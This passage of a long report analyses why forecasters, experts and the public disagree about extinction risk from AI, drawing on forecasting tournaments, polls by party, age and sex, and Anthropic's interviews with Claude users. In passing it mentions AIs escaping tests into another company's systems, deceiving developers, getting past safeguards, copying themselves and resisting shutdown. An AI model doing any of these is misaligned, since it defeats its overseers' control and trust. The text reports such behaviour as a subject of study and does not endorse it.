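| If it doesn't | 0.196 percent | 19.4 percent | 19.2 |

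Blake gave a 15 percent chance of a "yes" and Yael 31.5 percent, which the researchers combined into about 22 percent. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and after a "no" by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. Nearly all of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. A finding of dangerous abilities would push them further apart, as the first incident did in the invented example.

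### When the same news points in opposite directions

In the example of the two priors, both people agreed on how strong the evidence was, but the real participants often didn't. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if an event happened and, in brackets, if it didn't.

| Event | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1 percent (0.1) | 25 percent (22.8) |
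| AIs kill large numbers of people in two incidents, the later one worse | 1.3 percent (0.1) | 17 percent (23.4) |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 0.1 percent (0.1) | 6 percent (32.4) |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 0.2 percent (0.12) | 40 percent (18.9) |

The METR finding would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about ten, so the sceptics were open to evidence, but they wanted to see a dangerous ability before they worried about it. The concerned group already expected such abilities but disagreed about what finding them would mean. Some thought it would show that danger was close, while others thought it would be good news because it would mean that the tests worked and people had caught the problem in time.

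The row about deadly incidents is stranger, because the concerned participants' median estimate was lower if AIs had killed many people. A plausible reason is that a disaster might frighten governments into acting. The participants had considered that question for about an hour, but when they answered a similar one in about ten minutes, their median went up to 37 percent. People's views about what evidence means may be less settled than their views about the risk itself.

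Participants were most evenly split over economic growth. The researchers asked how their estimates of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, which would probably require very powerful AI. Ten people said this would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups were divided. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable, while others thought that an AI that people could use so profitably must be fairly controllable.

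This kind of disagreement can lead people with the same prior to different estimates. Suppose two people both put the risk at 20 percent. One thinks a year of such growth is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming, and the other thinks it is half as probable. After such a year, the first will put the risk at 33 percent and the second at 11 percent. No amount of growth data would make their estimates converge until they agreed about what growth implies.

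### Whose opinion counts as evidence?

For each side, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more, and the concerned group's was whether the alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about the alignment researchers said that such a change would make no difference.

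Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were probably treating their peers' reactions as evidence, though loyalty to their own side is another possible explanation. If people whose reasoning you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. This is a reasonable way to learn when you can't check everything yourself, but it means that people who trust different experts will get different evidence from the same announcement. If the sceptics had never trusted an alignment researcher's alarm, they had no reason to treat that researcher's reassurance as new evidence.

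### What each side finds extraordinary

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a few decades. The concerned group found it more extraordinary that humanity would go on surviving alongside AI cleverer than itself, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

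Each side chose a reference class, a set of past cases to use as a guide. The sceptics compared AI with earlier technologies, which people adopted more slowly than enthusiasts predicted. The concerned group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as early humans. Neither comparison is obviously right, because AI is a product that companies sell, unlike early humans, but no earlier product could make its own plans.

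They also built their estimates in opposite ways. A sceptic typically listed everything that had to go wrong before everyone died: someone builds a superintelligent AI, it develops harmful goals, people fail to notice, and so on. A concerned participant listed everything that had to go right for people to survive. Invented numbers show how much this matters. If five things must go wrong and each has a 26 percent chance, the risk is:

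0.26⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

If four things must go right and each has a 95 percent chance, the risk is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent

Neither list sounds unreasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' final medians. Both calculations treat the items as independent, which they probably aren't. An AI that had already deceived its developers would be more likely to get past the next safeguard, so the sceptic's fifth step should be much more likely than 26 percent once the other four have happened. A society that had solved one safety problem might also be better than average at solving the next, which would lower the concerned participant's figure.

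This disagreement partly reflected how much weight each group gave to theory. The concerned group gave weight to arguments with several logical steps, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought such arguments show what is possible but not how likely it is. If most experts accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 2 percent, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change.

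Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why some people prefer theory and others prefer precedent. They mention explicit argument, outlooks hard to put into words, and motives unrelated to the truth as possible reasons, but their project couldn't distinguish between them.

### This century or this millennium

Some of the disagreement was about timing. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in people's ratings of their own lives.

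| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6 percent | 35 percent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12 percent | 3 percent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20 percent | 1 percent |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70 percent | 60 percent |

These are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100 percent. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of something terrible, so they weren't optimists by this measure, but they expected it later than the concerned group did. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three sceptics answered "never".

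Yet the sceptics, like the other group, saw about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics thought that the last few percent of tasks, robotics and cautious adoption would hold AI back after that, and that killing everyone, including people in remote places, would be very hard. The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1 percent and the other group's was 32 percent.

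The similar totals for the next thousand years are weak evidence of consensus, because nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3000 and many participants stressed that they weren't claiming to predict distant events with confidence. The sceptics gave low estimates for this century but didn't want to ignore the problem. One, whom the researchers call Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

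### Experts who agree on the danger but not on which danger

People who all expect serious harm from AI still disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who thought that most types of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. This removes some disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

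When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the list of 24 risks, 26.8 percent included AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent. So the experts shared some priorities, but nearly three-quarters left out even the most common choice.

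They agreed more about who should prevent a disaster than about what the disaster would be. For most of the risks, they assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The study also shows how much a definition can change an estimate. Its threshold for a catastrophe included a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030. The experts were answering questions about disasters of very different sizes, so a reader who saw "more than 10 percent" in one headline and "0.35 percent" in another might overestimate how much they disagreed.

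### How the early forecasts have aged

The estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent date from May 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but some of the shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI advances that did happen an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

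Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more, which is some reason to trust the superforecasters less about the pace of AI. However, the two averages cover only advances that happened. Someone who answered 100 percent to every question would beat both groups on that measure, so a fair score would also have to include advances that people forecast but that never happened.

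It is less clear what the sceptics should now think about extinction. Faster progress should raise their estimates, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, and several sceptics had relied on delays. But in 2023 they already thought that very powerful AI would almost certainly arrive this century. They doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to, and a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence on either point. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. This is more relevant, because the sceptics had asked for real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. However, the METR question also requires an AI that can copy itself and resist being switched off.

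### Does unfamiliarity make experts less worried?

Perhaps many experts are unworried because they have never studied the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, mostly academics, and found that their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

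The two clusters' views overlapped. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. These people may think the danger deserves some attention but less than it gets.

Many of these experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. People who knew less tended to worry less. For example, 41 percent of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it.

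Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity go with only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. About one in ten respondents were AI safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry about the risks, and this group could produce much of the correlation. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer.

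Concern about AI could also be the reason some people know more about it. A graduate student who is frightened by AI might read about alignment and learn what instrumental convergence means, while a classmate who thinks the idea is silly doesn't bother. Or both their concern and their knowledge could depend on the people around them, if one student's friends talk about AI safety at dinner and the other's don't.

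An experiment can separate these possibilities by giving some people the arguments and seeing whether they become more worried. Field tried this in his survey by randomly assigning respondents to read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

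The sceptics in the 2023 project hardly changed their views, although they had much more exposure than the Harvard audience. Many in that audience changed theirs after about an hour of talk and questions in March 2026. Kestin and Soares asked people afterwards how much they already knew about the subject before the talk.

| Knowledge before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
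|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 percent | None | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 percent | 10 percent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 percent | 3 percent | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | None | 20 percent | −4 points |

The fall among the experts reflects just two people. The rest of the pattern is clearer, and it fits the idea that arguments about extinction have most effect on people who haven't heard them before. Unfamiliarity may explain why some people are unconcerned, but it doesn't explain the sceptics who have spent weeks on the subject. It also explains little about this audience's starting views. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject were no more worried than people who knew little, contrary to what Field's result would suggest.

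But the audience was far from typical. Their median estimate before the talk was already between 40 and 60 percent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The Harvard audience also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed their estimates up.

About 180 people attended and 129 filled in the survey before the talk, but the comparison covers only the 89 who also filled in the one after it. If some of the other 40 left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate how persuasive the event was. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin did put counterarguments to him on stage, but no comparison group heard a sceptic give the main talk, and newcomers who heard one might have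 moved just as far in the other direction.

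## How much do politics, sex, age, education and religion explain?

Politics has begun to divide Americans over whether AI could end humanity, but it is still hard to predict how worried someone is from their background. Differences by sex, age, education and religion are mostly small, and the researchers who measured them usually asked about AI in general, not about extinction.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

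YouGov (2023) has repeatedly asked about AI ending the human race since April 2023, and it reports that liberals' answers have changed a great deal in that time while conservatives' have not.

| Very or somewhat concerned | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42 percent | 61 percent | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45 percent | 44 percent | −1 |

The rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. Even if YouGov had questioned only 100 liberals in September, the margin of error would have been about 10 points.

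In 2023, fear of extinction was not specific to liberals or conservatives. The April poll found that 46 percent of all adults were concerned. If the figures for liberals and conservatives come from the same poll, moderates and people without a political label must have been the most worried.

Some of the gap probably existed before the warnings of September 2026. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, a survey from February and March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The comparison is rough because the technology could be something other than AI and not every Democrat is a liberal.

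### Why did only liberals become more worried?

Donald Trump's return to the White House in 2025 could explain it. People tend to trust the government less when the other party runs it, and those who doubt the government will control a dangerous technology have more reason to fear that technology. In the same YouGov survey, 50 percent of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 29 percent of Democrats. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Democrats and independents doubted the government would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

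The parties have also swapped places on AI in general. In May 2021, when Joe Biden was president, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, as O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues found in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). By spring 2026, a Fox News poll found that 53 percent of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

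But if the party in power were the whole explanation, conservatives should have become less worried when Trump took office, and their figure fell by only one point. The explanation can survive if something else, such as faster AI progress, made everyone more worried at the same time. Suppose that Trump's return raised liberals' concern and lowered conservatives' by the same amount:

general rise + party effect = 19

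general rise − party effect = −1

The general rise would then be 9 points and the party effect 10. Both are believable after a summer in which AI systems broke out of tests, but any two changes can be split this way, so this arithmetic shows only that the explanation is possible.

Distrust of AI companies is a weaker explanation for the trend. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, a large majority distrust the companies' leaders. That majority must include many conservatives, whose fear of extinction hasn't grown. Distrust can also make people less afraid, if they decide that the warnings are marketing. It could explain the trend only if it had grown mainly among liberals, which a single poll can't show.

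People also take cues from politicians they trust. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, who wanted to "pump the brakes" on AI until there were rules to prevent grave harm. But conservatives also heard a warning from a Republican senator, Ted Cruz. Politicians follow their voters too, so voters could be influencing the senators instead. An experiment could isolate the effect of a politician's words by showing Van Hollen's statement to a random half of a group of Democrats and then asking all of them about the risk of extinction from AI.

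Perhaps liberals have become more worried about technology in general, and extinction is one of many worries. The YouGov survey from February and March gives this some support.

| Concerned about technology's effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75 percent | 39 percent | 36 |
| Economic inequality | 70 percent | 44 percent | 26 |
| Discrimination | 70 percent | 44 percent | 26 |
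| The survival of the human race | 46 percent | 37 percent | 9 |
| Moral values | 63 percent | 75 percent | −12 |

A Democrat who dislikes AI because of the electricity it uses may be more willing to believe other bad things about it. But Democrats didn't become gloomier about AI in general, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* surveys (2026) by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The share of Democrats who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 45 percent in February and March and 41 percent in June and July.

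The most likely explanation is that alarming news reached both sides but frightened liberals more because they had less faith in the people in charge. A Democratic presidency would be a good test of this, because conservatives should then become more worried and liberals less.

### Why do other surveys find almost no partisan gap?

Several surveys have found that Democrats and Republicans worry about AI almost equally, including Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and a July 2026 report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Neither result is about extinction, and both surveys predate September 2026.

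| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | June 2025 | 51 percent | 50 percent |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | Published July 2026 | 85 percent | 84 percent |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country (Annenberg) | June–July 2026 | 41 percent | 36 percent |
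| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53 percent | 29 percent |

The Wisconsin question is also easy to say yes to. Someone slightly uneasy about deepfakes and someone who expects AI to kill everyone can both call it "somewhat" risky. When about 85 percent of each party says yes, the question can hardly show whether one party feels more strongly. YouGov counted only people who called the risks "very serious" and found a 24-point gap between the parties. The September warnings may also have widened that gap, so the wording may not explain all of it.

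Partisan differences also depend on which effect of AI people are asked about. In the Annenberg surveys, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for employment, but 57 percent of each party expected it to be good for medical research. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about who would win and lose economically from AI already tended to follow party lines.

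These surveys are consistent with the trend among liberals, because people in different parties can agree about AI in general and still disagree about its worst outcomes.

### What does it mean to explain 8 percent?

Another study that found almost no political divide also measured how much a person's background as a whole matters. In *What’s scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. They rated 16 worries, including scams, job loss and AI weapons, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The researchers averaged each person's ratings, then tried to predict that average from 12 traits, including age, gender, education, income, religiosity, knowledge of AI and three measures of conservatism. They used a regression, a method for estimating how much each of several traits contributes to a result.

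All 12 traits together explained 8 percent of the variation in concern. To see what this means, imagine guessing the scores of strangers. If you know nothing about them, your best guess for everyone is the average. Suppose that your typical error is then 1 point. If you learn all 12 facts about each stranger, it shrinks to:

√(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96 points

So the 12 facts together make your guesses only about 4 percent more accurate. They explain 8 percent of the variation among the 403 people, which doesn't mean that background causes 8 percent of a person's fear or determines the views of 8 percent of people. The 8 percent is also slightly too high, because 12 useless traits would explain about 3 percent of the variation by chance. The real figure is probably nearer 5 percent.

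The other 92 percent covers everything the researchers left out, such as people's friends, their jobs and the news they follow. These 12 traits therefore have little effect, but people's surroundings could still have a large one. Some of the remainder is careless answering, but people's views of AI are fairly stable. When Annenberg asked the same people twice, about four months apart, how AI would affect the country, their answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

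None of the political measures predicted overall concern. Including three overlapping measures in one regression can obscure their individual effects, but the researchers also looked at each worry separately. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Conservatism had no link with the other 14 worries, including the worry that people would hand over increasing control to AI.

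This study can't show who fears extinction, because its overall score gives a worry about scams as much weight as a worry about autonomous weapons. YouGov did ask about extinction, and 61 percent of liberals said they were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives. In a group made up equally of liberals and conservatives, that gap amounts to a correlation of about 0.17, which means politics would explain only about 3 percent of the variation (the correlation squared).

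### Sex and education

Being a woman was one of only two traits that clearly predicted concern in the Clearer Thinking study. Women scored about a quarter of a point higher than otherwise similar men on the 0-to-4 scale. The difference was clearest for autonomous weapons, but even there the correlation was 0.17, so sex explained about 3 percent of the variation.

Education made no clear difference to concern in that study. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that better-educated people expected more benefit from AI and were more supportive of using it, as were men. These results are compatible, since a person can look forward to better medicine and still worry about surveillance. In the Fox News poll, 60 percent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable opinion of AI, compared with 54 percent of all voters. Fox News listed these women among the biggest drivers of pessimism,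 although the six-point difference is small.

### Age

Young Americans used to be much less wary of AI than older Americans, but by 2026 they had become nearly as wary. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
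| 18–29 | 31 percent | 42 percent | 55 percent | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34 percent | 48 percent | 51 percent | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41 percent | 59 percent | 47 percent | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43 percent | 61 percent | 59 percent | −2 |

Which age group looks most worried depends on the question. People over 65 were the most concerned in Pew's survey but the least pessimistic in Annenberg's, which was taken in about the same weeks. In Annenberg's survey, 30 percent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 47 percent of people under 30. An older person may dislike having to talk to a chatbot at the bank without expecting AI to harm the country. Younger Americans seemed more worried than older ones about extinction as early as April 2023.

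Age could also explain some of the change among liberals, who tend to be younger than conservatives. Suppose that four age groups, from youngest to oldest, make up 30, 35, 20 and 15 percent of liberals, and 12, 30, 30 and 28 percent of conservatives. If politics made no difference within each age group, the changes Pew has found by age since 2023 would raise liberals' concern by about 2 points and lower conservatives' by about 2, shifting the gap by 4 points. On YouGov's extinction question, the gap shifted by 20 points, from concern being 3 points higher among conservatives to 17 points higher among liberals. Unless changes in fear of extinction have differed between age groups much more than changes in general concern have, age is a minor part of the explanation.

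### Religion and spirituality

Spirituality was the other trait that predicted concern in the Clearer Thinking study. Its coefficient was 0.12, which Travis M. calls a very modest effect. Its strongest reported link was with worry about autonomous weapons, with a correlation of 0.25, so it explained about 6 percent of the variation in that worry. Spiritual people may object more strongly to a machine deciding who dies, though the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons.

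Religiosity had no clear effect of its own, but many religious people also call themselves spiritual, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression. Belonging to a particular church may also matter. In the Fox News poll, 52 percent of Catholics had a favourable opinion of AI, nine points more than voters as a whole. That comparison doesn't adjust for politics or income, and Republicans and voters from households with at least $100,000 a year were also more favourable than average.

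### Personality and P(doom)

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano studied personality and what they called P(doom) attitudes. They recruited 402 Americans online, had a random group talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, and then gave everyone questionnaires about AI, personality, loneliness and social life. Hedrih (2026) summarises their paper in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost.

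People who were more agreeable, sociable, socially competent, self-confident or comfortable with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, had less favourable views. Hedrih reports the direction of these links but not their size, so they could be as weak as those in the Clearer Thinking study.

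The name "P(doom)" is also misleading, because the participants didn't estimate a probability. They rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 5 percent chance might disagree because they don't spend time worrying about it. An anxious person may worry more about many things, including AI, without having a particular view about extinction.

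*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and Liehner, 2024) also found that personality and demographics influenced how people saw AI's risks and benefits. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) links Americans' concern about AI to their trust in science and to whether they prefer precaution or unrestricted innovation.

In *Conditional Values* (2026), a general belief in the benefits of science and technology was the most consistent predictor of attitudes to AI across many countries. It also dominated a statistical model's predictions in the combined data, although the model was almost as accurate without it. If the model had to pick out the person who views AI favourably from pairs in which only one does, removing the question about science would cause about two more mistakes in every 100 pairs, probably because people's other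 answers contain much of the same information.

### Do people fit their fears to their group?

Cultural cognition is people's tendency to fit their beliefs about disputed facts to the values that define their group. The Cultural Cognition Project, a group of scholars who study it, gives the examples of whether global warming is a serious threat and whether gun control makes society safer. A rancher whose neighbours all distrust environmental rules has little to gain from accepting climate science, since his opinion won't change the climate but could lose him friends. So he looks harder for flaws in a worrying study than in a reassuring one. In Bayesian terms, his group affects both his prior and the likelihood ratio he assigns to new evidence.

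Researchers often measure these values on two scales. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups that differ in race, sex, wealth or power. Egalitarians are more suspicious of many technologies than other people are, perhaps because they associate industry with inequality.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used their 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults to test whether such values predict attitudes to AI. They added two broader attitudes, dislike of risk and scepticism about technology, and compared a model that linked all four directly to views of AI with one that left out those links.

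| What the model predicted | Variation explained without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will benefit me | 13 percent | 27 percent |
| Whether AI will benefit society | 11 percent | 26 percent |
| Whether AI needs careful management | 9 percent | 24 percent |
| Whether the government should regulate AI | 8 percent | 20 percent |

Adding values roughly doubled, or more than doubled, the variation that the model could explain. Some of that improvement is almost automatic, because the researchers measured scepticism about technology with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and someone who agrees with that will naturally expect less from AI. It would be more surprising if individualism and egalitarianism alone had produced the same improvement, but the table doesn't separate their effect from that of scepticism about technology.

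Egalitarians also responded to AI differently than they had to other technologies. They expected more personal benefit from AI and were more supportive of using it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that they may have seen automated decisions as a way to weaken unfair hierarchies. That was before ChatGPT, and egalitarians may see AI differently now.

The survey didn't ask about extinction, and it tested only part of the theory. It shows that people's values are correlated with their opinions about AI, but it doesn't show that people adjust their opinions to match their group's. The same experience, such as losing a job to a machine, could shape both a person's values and their opinions about AI. Researchers could test the theory more directly by giving people identical evidence about extinction, attributing it at random to someone who shares their values or someone who doesn't, and checking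 whether the attribution affects how strong they think the evidence is.

Values also tend to change slowly, so they alone can't explain why liberals' fear of extinction rose by 19 points in about three years. Cultural cognition could explain the rise only if fear of AI had become a sign of which political side a person is on. The swap between the parties since 2021 suggests this may be happening, but 44 percent of conservatives still say they are concerned about extinction, so worry is far from a reliable sign of liberal politics.

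## How do country, work and everyday use of AI change what people fear?

People in rich Western countries tend to worry more about AI than people in most other places. People whose jobs AI can already do are more afraid of losing them, but people who use AI every day are less worried than people who never use it. It is unclear whether country, work or use causes any of these differences, and hardly any of the research covered extinction.

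### What 80,508 Claude users told a chatbot

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages.

People answered in their own words, whereas most polls have them tick boxes. The interviewer followed a set list of questions and improvised its follow-ups. It asked what people would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It also asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers, recording one main hope per person but every concern they raised. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11 percent raised none.

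| Concern | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 26.7 percent |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3 percent |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9 percent |
| Cognitive atrophy (losing skills by relying on AI) | 16.3 percent |
| Weak laws and oversight | 14.7 percent |
| Malicious use | 13.0 percent |
| Too many restrictions on AI | 11.7 percent |
| Existential risk | 6.7 percent |

The 6.7 percent is about 5,400 people, but some of them may not have had extinction in mind, because the category also covers AI that becomes uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned. More people complained that AI was too restricted.

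We can't conclude that the other 93 percent think AI is safe, because nobody mentioned extinction to them. The 7 percent who did raise it are close to the 9 percent of British adults who, Rethink Priorities estimates, would name AI as a likely cause of extinction without being prompted.

The interview may also have kept the figure low. It asked about hopes first, and someone who has just described how AI could save her time is more likely to complain about its mistakes than to bring up human extinction. All the participants already used Claude, which excluded people who avoid AI out of fear. Some participants may have found it awkward to tell an AI company's chatbot that AI could kill everyone.

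### Regional differences

People in poorer regions were more likely to have no concerns at all.

| Region | Raised no concern | Not positive about AI overall | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18 percent | 24 percent | 18 percent |
| Central Asia | 17 percent | 31 percent | 16 percent |
| South Asia | 17 percent | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Western Europe | 9 percent | 36 percent | 23 percent |
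| North America | 8 percent | 35 percent | 25 percent |
| Oceania | 8 percent | 36 percent | 24 percent |

About 2,000 participants lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the margin of error on the 18 percent is below two percentage points, too small to explain the gap with North America. Central Asia's figures are much less reliable because fewer than 500 people there took part.

People's worries also differed by region. Weak laws and oversight came up more often in North America (18 percent) and Oceania (19 percent) than in the world as a whole (15 percent), and Western Europeans were the most concerned about surveillance and privacy. Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry about who controls AI, while East Asians worry more about what using it does to a person. The claim about East Asians rests on small differences. In East Asia, 18 percent raised cognitive atrophy and 13 percent a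 loss of meaning, each only one or two points above the world average. East Asians differed more from the world average on surveillance, which only 7 percent raised, about half the global share.

Anthropic also reports that people in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America tended to talk about jobs and unreliable answers rather than abstract dangers such as existential risk. But they raised fewer concerns of almost every kind. They may have given shorter answers, which would have left Claude fewer worries to count. Researchers could check this by comparing answers of the same length. Claude may also be better at spotting a worry in English than in Uzbek, which would make regions appear to differ even if they didn't. Researchers could check that by having native speakers sort a sample by hand.

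### Why would people in poorer countries be more optimistic?

An entrepreneur in Uganda told the interviewer that it was very difficult to get funding from Africa, and that building technology was probably the only way into the market. For someone in that position, AI is an opportunity, and Anthropic suggests this as one explanation for the regional pattern. It also suggests that AI may not yet have reached many workplaces in poorer countries, that people there may have more urgent problems, and that the Claude users among them may be unusually keen on new technology.

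| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI is an opportunity | Within a country, the people who expect to gain most from AI are the most optimistic |
| AI has barely arrived | Worry grows as more workplaces adopt AI |
| Other problems are more urgent | People raise few worries about AI unprompted, but many when a pollster asks about them |
| Claude users are unusual | The pattern shrinks or reverses in a survey of the whole population |

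Unusual users could account for much of the gap on their own. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), an estimated 27.5 percent of working-age people in developed countries used a generative AI tool in early 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the developing world. Suppose that people in a rich country and a poor country have identical opinions. In each, 2 people in 100 have no concerns about AI, and both of them use it. The share of AI users without concerns would then be:

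rich country: 2 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 7 percent

poor country: 2 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 13 percent

The poor country's users are almost twice as likely to have no concerns, even though its population is no more optimistic. The actual shares with no concerns were 8 percent in North America and 18 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that everyone without concerns uses AI, but the true effect could also be larger for a single product such as Claude, because fewer people use it than use AI in general.

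### What do surveys of whole populations find?

For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Gallup did the survey in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

| | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| China | 56 percent | 13 percent |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48 percent | 27 percent |
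| World | 39 percent | 28 percent |
| United States | 32 percent | 34 percent |
| Eastern Africa | 22 percent | 51 percent |

In all four African regions, more people expected harm than help from AI. Claude users' answers would suggest the opposite, most likely because Claude users there are far from typical. Only 29 percent of people in Eastern Africa had been online in the past month. Worldwide, 44 percent of people with internet access thought AI would mostly help, compared with 28 percent of those without it.

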